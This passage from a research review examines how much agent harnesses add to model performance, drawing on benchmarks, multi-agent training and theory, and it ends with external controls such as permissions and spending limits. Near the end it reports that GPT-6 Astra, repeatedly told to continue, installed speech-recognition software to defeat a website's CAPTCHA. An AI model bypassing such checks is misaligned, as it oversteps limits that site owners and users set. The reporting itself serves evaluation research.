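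How far memory has lagged behind planning and tool use depends on the kind of memory. Long context did not lag, since Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a million-token window, in February 2024, seven months before o1. Researchers had trained models to manage their own context by June 2025, the date Sang and colleagues give for MEM1, which learned to compress its memory at every step. OpenAI released its first model trained for compaction that November, about 14 months after o1 and seven months after o3, but code still determines when compaction happens in Codex. Persistent memory in the parameters was still a research topic two years after o1, so that lag has not ended. The forecast's claim about memory could still come true by the end of 2027 with the parameters fixed during use, because it requires only that the model make the decisions about memory. A model could learn to manage a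 folder of notes much as Search-R1 learned to use a search engine, although the reward for a good note might not arrive until weeks after the model wrote it.

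## How much the harness still adds to performance

Models and harnesses have improved together, so researchers can't tell from a rise in an agent's score alone which of them caused it. They can find out by changing one and keeping the other fixed. If planning, tool use and memory are moving into the model, its score should depend less on the harness over time. Several experiments from 2026 measured how much one model's score changes when only the harness changes, which is called harness sensitivity here. The changes ranged from almost nothing to more than 70 points out of 100.

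### Separating the model from the harness

The most informative experiments run every model in every harness on the same tasks. Researchers can then compare models by their average scores across harnesses, and harnesses by their average scores across models. A model may also do unusually well or badly in a particular harness, which statisticians call an interaction.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, measure the interaction between model m and harness h as

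I_mh = Q_mh − Q_m − Q_h + Q

Q_mh is the average score of model m in harness h, Q_m is the model's average over all harnesses, Q_h is the harness's average over all models, and Q is the average of the whole table. If the effects of models and harnesses simply added up, the pair would score Q_m + Q_h − Q. The residual I_mh is Q_mh minus this expected score.

Nine of the benchmark's scores, out of 100, are enough to show the calculation:

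| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | Goose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.7 | 65.1 | 25.9 | 50.9 |
| Average | 64.4 | 68.5 | 54.8 | 62.6 |

The expected score for Kimi K3 in Claude Code is 65.5 + 64.4 − 62.6 = 67.3. It scored 60.0, so the residual is −7.3. For Qwen in Goose, the expected score is 43.1 and the residual is −17.2.

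GPT-5.6 Sol has a residual of +7.9 in Goose, although it scored about the same in all three harnesses. Qwen's failure lowered Goose's average, which made GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary score there look like a good match. A residual therefore depends on which other models and harnesses are in the table. When the table includes all ten models and seven harnesses, Kimi's residual in Claude Code is −6.9 and Qwen's in Goose is −24.4.

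Part of any residual may be luck, because an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang and colleagues measured this by running each of five open models with each of five harnesses three times on 107 medical tasks. They split the total variation in scores into shares for the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and chance differences between runs. The harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the total variation.

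### Ten models in seven harnesses

The October 2026 version of Harness-Bench has 300 tasks based on office and software work, such as cleaning sales data or collecting documents and sending reminders for missing ones. Each task has three to seven parts. A program checks the finished files and gives credit for each part that is entirely correct, but an agent that tampers with protected files or discloses sensitive data gets zero for the whole task. The main results cover the 274 tasks without images or other media. Each model attempted each of these tasks once in each harness.

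For nine of the ten models, scores with the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, partly because Goose has no tool for reading text files, so models have to use the command line. In 261 Qwen runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, the model called nonexistent tools 69 times, and 68 of those calls were attempts to read a file. Other models used the command line. Qwen's calls to nonexistent tools occurred on only 33 tasks, so they cannot explain the whole gap. On some tasks, Qwen made the right decisions in Goose but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote the files.

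Models with higher average scores tended to be less sensitive to the harness. The rank correlation between a model's average score and the spread of its scores across harnesses was −0.76, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a very low score on one harness both lowers a model's average and widens its spread. Without Qwen, the correlation was −0.67. Also excluding Gemma-4-31B, the next weakest model, leaves eight models and a correlation of about −0.52, calculated from the published scores.

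The harness affected how often models completed a whole task more than it affected their average scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average, and its scores varied little, but it got every part of a task right 23% of the time in Claude Code and 32% in Hermes. GLM-5.3 completed 22% of tasks in Codex and 36% in OpenCode, although its average scores in the two were less than two points apart. A purchasing agent that found the right supplier but left the delivery address off the order would earn most of the points in such a test, even though the goods would not be delivered.

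The benchmark also shows that the importance of the harness depends on which models are in the comparison. Splitting the variation in its 70 published averages gives these shares:

| Models included | Model | Harness | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen and Gemma | 31% | 28% | 41% |

The last row covers eight models whose averages are within five points of one another, so the choice of model explains less. A researcher who compares only similar models may conclude that the harness matters more than the model, though comparing strong models with weak ones would lead to the opposite conclusion.

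Much of the last column may be chance, because each pair ran only once. If repeating a run changes the score on a single task by a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 274 tasks would vary by about 1.5 points, which is close to the typical residual of 1.6 among the eight similar models. Yao and colleagues checked more directly by choosing the best harness for each model on some tasks and testing the choice on others. Compared with using one harness for every model, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points, but it raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points, a small but real benefit.

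### Which parts still help

An experiment that swaps whole harnesses cannot show which part made the difference. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, added parts one at a time. Their main test was MLE-bench, which uses past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle and ranks an agent's entry against those of the human contestants. Their longest runs gave each agent 24 hours and one graphics processor.

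In the simplest version, the model could only write text, and the harness ran its program and sent back any error message. Giving the model direct access to the files and the command line produced the largest improvement in the study and helped both weak and strong models.

The researchers then used code to control the search for a better solution. After each attempt, the harness prompted the agent to build on the latest solution, build on the best one, follow a formula that balanced promising solutions with neglected ones, or start again. The largest difference between any two methods was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6. A single 24-hour session in which the model decided what to try next won more medals than any of them. For these models, controlling the search in code, as Tree of thoughts did, no longer seems to help.

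Adding more agents to the single session did not help either. The researchers tested this on 14 competitions:

| Setup | Competitions with a medal | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 55.7% | 66.5 |
| One session that can start subagents | 45.2% | 63.6 |
| Three separate sessions at once | 52.4% | 67.8 |
| Three sessions that can send one another messages | 33.3% | 58.9 |

The three separate sessions shared one machine and may have slowed one another down. They also had trouble choosing which solution to submit. If they had always submitted their best one, their average percentile would have been 71.8.

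Brilliantov and colleagues also compared the single session with four published harnesses designed for this kind of work. With frontier models, none did significantly better. With GLM 5.2, the single session won medals in 62.5% of competitions, and the best of the four harnesses won them in 47.1%. On NatureBench, a set of scientific research tasks, Kimi K3 beat the best published result about as often in the plain session (26.7% of tasks) as in the AiScientist harness (27.1%). The smaller Gemma 4 31B had a higher average in one of the elaborate harnesses, but the margins of error overlapped, so it is unclear whether the harness helped.

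With GLM 5.2, model use in the plain session cost about $12 per run, six times as much as with AiScientist, because the session keeps resending its growing history to the model. But renting the graphics processor for a day cost at least $24, so a more economical harness would have saved only part of the bill.

There is similar evidence for programming. A 2026 study by Sghaier and colleagues, cited by Brilliantov and colleagues, examined 35 releases of software-engineering harnesses and found no statistically significant improvement on SWE-bench when the model stayed the same. This suggests that much of the progress on that test came from the models, though it does not rule out small gains from the harnesses.

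Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Model* that how much the harness adds depends on the task. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in two harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, and OpenCode, a full commercial-style harness. On 300 bug repairs from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6.0 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. DeepSeek-R1, the weakest DeepSeek model, gained little from OpenCode. Later DeepSeek models gained more, but the strongest, V4-Pro, solved 34.3% of the problems in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. These results suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from a complex harness, and that it can stop needing one as it improves further.

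ProgramBench gave the opposite pattern. Its tasks ask an agent to recreate a whole program from scratch, using a working copy that the agent can run. Only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. To find out why, Hu and colleagues added parts to the simple harness and ran two strong models on all 200 tasks:

| Change to the simple harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
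| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| A to-do list for planning | Small gain | Small gain |
| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| General-purpose programming subagents | Loss | Loss |
| All of these, plus saved instructions | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| OpenCode instead | +8.8 | +7.3 |
| Claude Code instead | +9.5 | +7.6 |

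The specialised subagents studied the original program's behaviour, compared it with the copy and reviewed the result. Together, the added parts seem to have helped mainly by improving how the agent explored. In one task, the agent in the simple harness examined the original program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. With all the parts added, it examined the program 43 times and passed 68%. In another task, the agent in the simple harness stopped after examining the program three times and passed 62%, while the agent in the fuller harness examined it 45 times and passed 75%.

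Compression cut the text sent to the models by 54% and 77%, but it probably removed requirements that the agent needed later. MemAct improved results with a model trained to choose what to delete, though its tasks were searches for facts. Badly designed compression can do even more harm. In 38 of 237 inspected Harness-Bench runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the Nanobot harness replaced tool results with a compaction notice before the model had read them.

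The ProgramBench results are harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues ran every model in non-thinking mode, without the long reasoning that models learn through reinforcement learning, whereas Brilliantov and colleagues ran nearly all of theirs at maximum reasoning effort. Some of the gain from specialised subagents may therefore have come from replacing planning that the models could have done themselves. Repeating the ProgramBench experiment with reasoning switched on would be a good test of the forecast's first claim, which requires that scripted steps bring no benefit on varied tasks.

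### When the harness changes the ranking

Other studies found much larger effects, even with the strongest models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, compared 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the two leading models solved the following numbers:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
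| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

Claude leads in the first harness and trails in the others. With one counted run per task, a lead of five tasks could easily be luck, but GPT's lead of 19 in PI is much too large for that. So there is stronger evidence that the harness changes the gap between these models than that it reverses their order. For GPT-6 Astra, PI cost $4.66 per task, compared with $19.94 for DeepSeek Harness.

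Many of the failures had mundane causes. OpenHands stops a run if the model keeps repeating a failing action. This ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an edit request without the text to insert. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs waited for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, which may be one reason it did well there. Broken connections to the company serving the model cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in PI on Terminal-Bench, and these counted as failures.

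One image-editing task shows how such a detail can decide the result. Kimi K3 wrote a command that left GIMP waiting forever. In PI, the run stayed stuck until the 40-minute deadline and failed. In openJiuwen, the command timed out after five minutes, and Kimi then read the error, worked out its mistake and passed the task. The failed run gives no evidence about Kimi's ability to recover, because the model never received an error.

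Repeated runs confirm that luck does not explain all of the swings. *When Agents Fail* reports four attempts at every task. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, MiniMax M3 averaged 87.0% in Codex and 12.7% in PI. On a set of 45 bug repairs, it scored 30.6% in Codex and 62.8% in OpenCode. Of the four harnesses, Codex was the best for this model on LOCA-Bench and the worst on the repairs. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher than MiniMax on those repairs in Codex but lower in OpenCode.

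Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among similar frontier models. They cite a leaderboard from the software vendor Morph, on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in the standard harness. Simplifying a harness can also improve performance. They cite an agent at the software company Vercel, whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% after engineers cut its tools from 15 to two.

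They also ran their own experiment on 100 bug repairs, with two runs for each pair:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average variance from changing the harness was 7.8 times that from changing the model. The ranking also differed in each column. However, Zhang and colleagues chose three models close together on a leaderboard and built three harnesses meant to differ, so a high ratio was likely from the start. Two of the changes in ranking depend on gaps of half a point, which is one run in 200. The finding that all three models gained at least 8.5 points from the full harness is firmer. That harness checked the agent's work at every step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier saved state.

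Two other studies differ in the same way. According to *How good is your harness?*, choosing the best harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 improves the score about as much as choosing the best model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that chance could explain every gap between harnesses except the largest. But each harness had its own pattern of failures, which appeared with both models tested. OpenCode's agents, for example, tended to sit idle until time ran out. A harness can therefore affect how an agent fails, and how much supervision it needs, without clearly changing how often it succeeds.

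### Whether a model needs its maker's harness

Companies can train a model in the harness they sell with it, so the model may learn that harness's tools and conventions. A test in a different harness could then understate the model's ability. In the study of 66 combinations, Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks but scored 7.9 points higher in OpenHands on the third. GPT-6 Astra did best in PI, which has only four tools, on two benchmarks and in openJiuwen on the other, but never in Codex.

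The finance-software company Ramp compared models in their makers' harnesses with the same models in a generic harness that offered only a command line. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, reanalysed the results for 13 models and listed the three that lost most and the three that lost least:

| Model | Intelligence index | Maker's harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
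|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

The index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines results on many benchmarks. Across all 13 models, those with higher index scores tended to lose less in the generic harness. The p-value was 0.051, so a trend at least this strong would appear about 5% of the time if index scores and losses were unrelated. The index accounted for about 30% of the variation in the losses.

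So the trend could easily have other explanations. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, but Terra lost nine points more. The top two models in the table are both from Anthropic, and two of the three models with the largest losses are from OpenAI. The trend may therefore partly reflect how each company trains its models, or how much its own harness adds.

Training can remove at least some of this dependence. Li and colleagues cite an experiment with Polar, a system that trains a model while it works inside an existing harness. The same model gained 0.6 points from training in Qwen Code, its maker's own harness, and 22.6 points from training in Codex, presumably because it had already learned to use Qwen Code. They also cite work in which agents trained in a minimal harness did much worse after the tools changed. A low score in an unfamiliar harness may therefore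 result from a gap in training that the model's developer could close.

On very long tasks, the harness may affect a model's reliability more than it affects the best result the model can reach. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models 36 research and engineering tasks with limits of two to twelve hours. Each model ran three times per task in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in its maker's harness. On a scale from 0 to 1, no model's best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035 between harnesses, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. The average over three runs changed more, with Kimi K2.7 Code scoring 0.055 higher in its maker's harness than in Claude Code.

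The same researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite part of the harness for another model, LongCat-2.0, after watching it work on three tasks. The new version raised LongCat's average by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same type. It also raised GPT-5.5's average on tasks of that type by 0.03, but did not clearly improve results on other kinds of work. Much of its value came from advice suited to one type of task.

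### Why the studies disagree

The studies start from different baselines. Brilliantov and colleagues started with a session that already gave a strong model files, a command line and a way to run long jobs in the background, and they found little benefit in adding to it. The minimal harness in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did not retry failed steps, check the agent's work or help it recover from errors. Replacing a poor harness with a sound one can bring large gains even if adding to a sound one brings none. An engineer and a researcher who disagree about whether "the harness" matters may be thinking of different changes.

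How much the harness adds also depends on the type of task. Developers have worked on bug repair for years, and Hu and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained their models specifically for it. Recreating a whole program is a newer test. If this explanation is right, the harness helps most with kinds of work that training has not yet covered, and it adds less to each kind as models learn it. New uses for agents would still need engineering at first, even if the forecast is correct.

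A ceiling on scores can also make a harness look less useful. An agent that already solves 95% of tasks can gain at most five points from a new harness. One way to allow for this is to measure the share of failures the harness removes. Hu and colleagues quote SWE-bench Verified leaderboard results in which OpenHands raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 13.6 points from 52.8%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's by 5.5 points from 64.9%. OpenHands therefore removed 29% of the older model's failures and 16% of the newer one's. The benefit still shrank by this measure, so the ceiling does not explain the whole decline.

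Many of the surprising results also come from single runs, which can exaggerate differences. When researchers compare dozens of pairs and report the most extreme, some of those pairs will have been unusually lucky or unlucky. A study with few tasks may also fail to detect a modest difference. Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their margins of error are too wide for strong claims about effect size.

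### Tests that use one harness

A capability test with one harness measures what the model and that harness can do together. This is enough to show which model works best in that harness, but the score is closer to a minimum for what a model could do with any harness, because a better one might raise it. Suppose a company would add safeguards if a model could complete half of a set of dangerous tasks. A model that behaved as Claude Opus 4.5 did on SWE-bench Pro would fall below that threshold in one harness, at 45.9%, and exceed it in another, at 55.4%.

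Testers can reduce this risk by using several harnesses, including the model maker's own and a simple one that works well, and reporting the best result as well as the average. They should choose the best harness on one set of tasks and measure its score on another, as Yao and colleagues did, because otherwise luck will inflate the result. Reading the logs also helps, because a command that never finished is little evidence of what the model can do.

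Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in two harnesses and publishing the details of each harness, such as its tools, time limits, retry rules and method of compressing the history. These details are also necessary for measuring progress over time, because if a test's organisers change the harness between model generations, part of the apparent improvement may come from the new harness.

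The harness can change whether an agent respects limits as well as whether it succeeds. In one task that Li, Zhou and colleagues studied, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to solve the puzzle. Two of the harnesses then ended the run, which scored zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent the model a message to continue the task. After the second such message, the model installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the puzzle and received full marks. A safety test in either of the harnesses that ended the run would have recorded that the model handed the decision back to a person.

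## What remains outside the model and whether it will stay there

How long the harness will keep improving agents depends on why each part exists. Some code makes up for skills that models have not learned well, such as dividing work among several agents. Some code runs long searches that a model might reproduce only if it were larger or reasoned for much longer. Other code enforces limits that people would want even with a perfect model, such as how much an agent may spend. Training could make the code that divides up work unnecessary, but it would do little to remove the need for spending limits.

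### Training agents to work together

If the search for box suppliers grows into a job for four agents, something has to determine which suppliers each agent looks at and what the agents tell one another. In early systems, a programmer decided this in advance. MetaGPT, from August 2023, gave agents specialised roles on a kind of assembly line, and other systems had agents debate in front of a judge.

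The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides the work of coordinating agents into five decisions: when to start another agent, which agent to give a piece of work, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Zhang found none that explicitly used reinforcement learning to train the decision to stop among the 84 works the survey had collected as of May 2026.

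Training a team of agents is harder than training one, partly because of credit assignment. If the four agents find a good supplier, the result does not show which of them helped. One may have found the supplier while another spent its time on a firm that had closed, and a reward for the whole team reinforces what both did.

Each agent's teammates also keep changing. An agent may learn to send very short messages because its teammates ask questions when something is unclear. If the teammates then learn during training to stop asking, the short messages become a problem, even though the agent that writes them has not changed.

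GRPO, which compares attempts at the same question, also needs adapting. *Stronger-MAS* points out that prompts in a team differ by role and by turn, so the attempts are no longer directly comparable. *MARSHAL*, which trains models through self-play in cooperative and competitive games, calculates a separate advantage for each turn.

Moonshot avoided much of the difficulty by training only one member of the team. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on one of its models, describes an orchestrator that creates subagents and assigns each of them part of a job. The subagents are earlier versions of the model with frozen parameters, so they stay the same during training, apart from a planned switch from small subagents to larger ones. The reward adjusts only the orchestrator's decisions. Training treats the subagents' reports like search results, which the orchestrator reads but does not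 learn to write.

The orchestrator could still learn to do everything itself, or to start many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. Moonshot added two terms to the reward to prevent this:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures the final result, r_parallel rewards creating subagents, and r_finish rewards subtasks the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so eventually the reward depends only on the final result.

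Moonshot also limited the orchestrator by critical steps instead of total steps. A stage's critical steps are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the subagent that takes the most steps. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 40, the stage counts as 41 critical steps. Splitting the longest job between two subagents that take 20 steps each would reduce the count to 21 without changing the total work.

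| Test | Kimi K2.5 as a single agent | Kimi K2.5 with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test of large parallel jobs | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. But a limit on critical steps lets the total work grow with the number of subagents, so some of these gains may come from doing more work. The comparison is with a single agent, not with an untrained orchestrator, so it does not isolate the effect of training.

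*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison. Its teams consist of copies of one model, with no leader or assigned roles. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and can send or read messages whenever it chooses. The baseline is the same number of agents working separately, which counts as a success if any of them succeeds. If each agent has a 20% chance, four separate agents succeed 59% of the time and sixteen succeed 97% of the time. Communication is worth training only if it improves on those rates.

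The reward for a team is

R = S · (1 − 0.25u)

where S is 1 if any member gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and u is the share of the team's token allowance that it used. The software samples eight teams for each problem and compares their rewards, as GRPO does with single attempts. If two teams succeed using half their allowance, each has a reward of 0.875, and every token from every member of those teams gets the same positive advantage.

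One of the two tasks gives each agent a private number and asks the team for a complete sorted list. If each number has a 90% chance of reaching the agent that collects them, that agent gets every number 73% of the time with three teammates, but only 21% of the time with fifteen. Larger teams therefore need more reliable communication. In the other task, agents search identical mazes for an exit, and messages can save them from exploring the same rooms.

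Agents trained in teams of four and then put in teams of eight solved more than 25 times as many of the number problems as the strongest alternative. In the mazes, communicating agents repeated nearly 50% less work and beat separate agents by up to 9.4 percentage points, with equal budgets for training and use. Rewarding each agent for its own success undermined cooperation. The models were small and the tasks artificial. The number task is also impossible without communication, so the maze result is better evidence that teamwork can beat separate attempts. The penalty for using tokens gives a team a reason to finish early, which partly trains the decision that Zhang found missing.

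Training can also determine a team's size, roles and links, as in MasHost, a method Sang and colleagues describe. It can instead distil a team into one model. *ParaAgent* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 10,906 records of a team's work, then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting agent does not need teammates and can make up to three tool calls at once.

A trained coordinator can also direct models that its developers did not make. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write instructions for stronger models and decide which of them should communicate. The combination beat each of the stronger models working alone on difficult programming and science questions. Because the set of models it directed varied during training, the conductor could adapt to new ones.

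A model can be good at starting subagents but bad at using them. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B ran the most subagents at once, but the time saved depended on whether the main agent avoided unnecessary waiting and repeated work. This may help explain why extra agents did not improve the long machine-learning sessions described earlier. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs*, a guide from late November 2026, still calls such systems "hard to get working", though its small training example costs only about $50 to run.

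### Training a model to check its own work

Self-checking also began as a loop in the harness. Reflexion, from March 2023, prompted a model to evaluate its work, write a critique and try again. This reduced errors in question answering and programming, but it depended on how well the model could judge its own work. If a model does not notice that a price excludes delivery, for example, prompting it to look again helps little.

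SCoRe, from September 2024, used reinforcement learning over several turns to make a model better at correcting itself, although a fixed procedure still prompted the correction. Agent-R, from January 2025, searches for a successful continuation of a failed attempt and trains the model on the repaired version. AgentRefine and STeP exclude parts of the records of repaired attempts from training, presumably so that the model learns the repair but not the mistake. KnowSelf trains a model to judge when a check is worthwhile, since each check takes time and tokens.

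Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, measured how much of the benefit of an external checker a model can learn to achieve without one. A small model wrote strings of 64 nested brackets of four types. Whenever a checker flagged an error, the harness deleted the last four brackets and the model tried again. The researchers then trained a second model of the same size, the student, to signal its own deletions without a checker.

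| Method | Correct, usual mix of brackets | Correct, changed mix |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| Original model with a perfect checker | 99.6% | 87.3% |
| Student that corrects itself | 97.0% | 67.7% |

The student gained about half of what the perfect checker added on the usual mix, and about an eighth on the changed mix. It seems to have learned how to correct errors better than how to spot them in unfamiliar material. An external check should remain useful wherever it provides information the model lacks, for example by running a program or comparing a memo's prices with the suppliers' pages.

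### When a model cannot reproduce the whole search

Gai and colleagues also ask whether a model that can perform every step of a harness can learn to do the whole job alone. Their theorem uses a map of one-way streets. Checking whether a street runs directly from one junction to another takes a single lookup, but finding out whether any route leads from the first to the second requires combining many lookups.

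A harness can do this with a model that can only look up one street. The code keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, queries the model for the streets leading out of them and adds the new junctions to the list. For a map with N junctions, this takes at most N² queries and memory proportional to N. The student instead receives the whole map and has to answer without the harness.

The theorem states that no student can answer correctly for every map, given these assumptions:

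- The student is a transformer, the usual design of language model, with a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision and a size that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input.
- Its reasoning has at most c · log₂(n + 1) tokens, rounded up, where n is the length of the input and c is a fixed whole number.
- NL is not contained in TC⁰, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

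TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a manageable number of gates can solve. Under the first two assumptions, the student can solve only problems in TC⁰. NL is the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. Finding a route is one of the hardest problems in NL, because simple circuits can translate every other problem in NL into it. A student that always found the answer would mean that all of NL is in TC⁰, which contradicts the third assumption.

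Short reasoning does not change this because too few chains of reasoning are possible. A map with 1,000 junctions has about a million entries, so with c = 1 the student may write 20 tokens. If each token is one of two symbols, about a million chains are possible, and a circuit of manageable size can test them all at once. Each extra token doubles the number of chains, so the argument fails for long ones.

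We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about models that reason for thousands of tokens. The theorem also concerns every possible map, so a student could fail on a few strange ones and still handle all the maps anyone uses.

The experiments test the same idea on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target. In the backtracking harness, the model proposed a move, and the code kept or retracted it according to a checker's estimate of whether the puzzle could still be solved. The other harness used A*, a standard search algorithm. The code kept a queue of positions and repeatedly expanded the one with the lowest value of

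f = g + h

where g is the number of moves so far and h is the box's distance from the target. The model only picked the two most promising moves from each position.

Students the same size as the original model learned from written records of these searches. Those trained from scratch did worse than the original model without a harness, and those that started from the original model did about the same as it. Training on twenty times as many records made almost no difference. Larger students eventually outperformed the backtracking harness. A larger student also reduced the gap to the A* harness from 65 percentage points to 13, but no student closed it.

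In a separate test on arithmetic problems with 20 operations, the researchers trained models to write out only part of the calculation before answering. Accuracy rose sharply between 18 and 19 written steps, and models trained to write 19 or 20 steps matched the harness. Longer reasoning could therefore replace the harness, but only when the model wrote out nearly the whole calculation.

A similar gap appeared on competition mathematics. A harness that called a 1.7-billion-parameter model 85 times and combined its attempts in a tree reached 43.6%. A student model of the same size levelled off near 36%, compared with about 31% for the original model. Training more of the student's parameters helped little, but a 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap.

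These results probably overstate how much agents depend on such harnesses. A* can solve the Sokoban puzzles without any model, and one version of the backtracking checker ran its own search, so the students had to reproduce a conventional program as well as the model's part. The students learned only by imitation, and reinforcement learning might have led them to a different method. The mathematics model had its long reasoning switched off, and the larger student was presumably better at mathematics before training.

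The full record of a harness's calls can also be too long for a model to learn in one piece. With a 4-billion-parameter model specialised in proofs, trees of up to seven calls brought no clear benefit. A tree of 40 calls did, but a full record of it would run to about 1.4 million tokens, and the model's context window holds only 262,000.

Where the computation does fit, a developer can use a larger model or longer reasoning. An agent with a command line can instead write the search as a program and run it, which costs less. The theorem limits what a model can compute alone, but it does not prevent the model from deciding that a search is necessary and writing the code.

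### Models that write harnesses for weaker models

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model can write a harness that makes a weaker model more accurate on questions about people's beliefs and goals, such as where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. Each model that wrote a harness received 195 questions with answers and could revise its harness several times. The researchers then tested the finished harness on 3,900 questions without changing the weaker model's parameters.

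| Who wrote the harness for GPT-5.4-mini | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody (no harness) | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low reasoning effort | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest reasoning effort | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% |
| Human researchers | 93.9% |

The best single run reached 91.2%. For comparison, the larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a harness.

Every harness forced the answers into a fixed format, and 95% of them treated the four sets of questions differently. About half used ordinary code to work out some answers, while only 5% asked the model several times and took a vote, so the gains came largely from giving the weaker model less to work out. The harnesses GPT-5.5 wrote scored 100% on one set because its questions follow a pattern that simple rules can exploit. Such rules would not help much with a real colleague's beliefs.

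Harnesses helped the stronger model less. With the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini improved by an average of 26 percentage points and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 11. On two of the four sets, Gemini did slightly worse with a harness than without one.

GPT-5.4-mini also gained 19 points from harnesses that it wrote itself. While writing the harnesses, it had labelled examples and plenty of time to reason, and it could then apply the same code to thousands of questions. This is the opposite of internalisation, because it moves ability from a model into code. Harnesses can therefore remain in use after people stop designing them. Code may continue to make up for a weak model's mistakes while a stronger model decides what that code should do.

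### Controls that people want outside the model

A firm sets a spending limit for even a skilled, experienced buyer because the firm would bear the loss and wants a manager to approve the largest orders. The same reasoning applies to software that acts for the firm.

| Control | What the software does | Why a better model does not replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Blocks actions that the user has not allowed | Only the user can give or withdraw consent |
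| Identity | Proves which agent is calling and whom it acts for | Any program can type a false name |
| Records | Stores each action where the agent cannot alter it | An auditor needs evidence besides the agent's own account |
| Spending limits | Refuses payments above a set amount | The firm decides how much it is willing to lose |
| Private data | Keeps files from the model unless it needs them | A model cannot reveal text it has never received |

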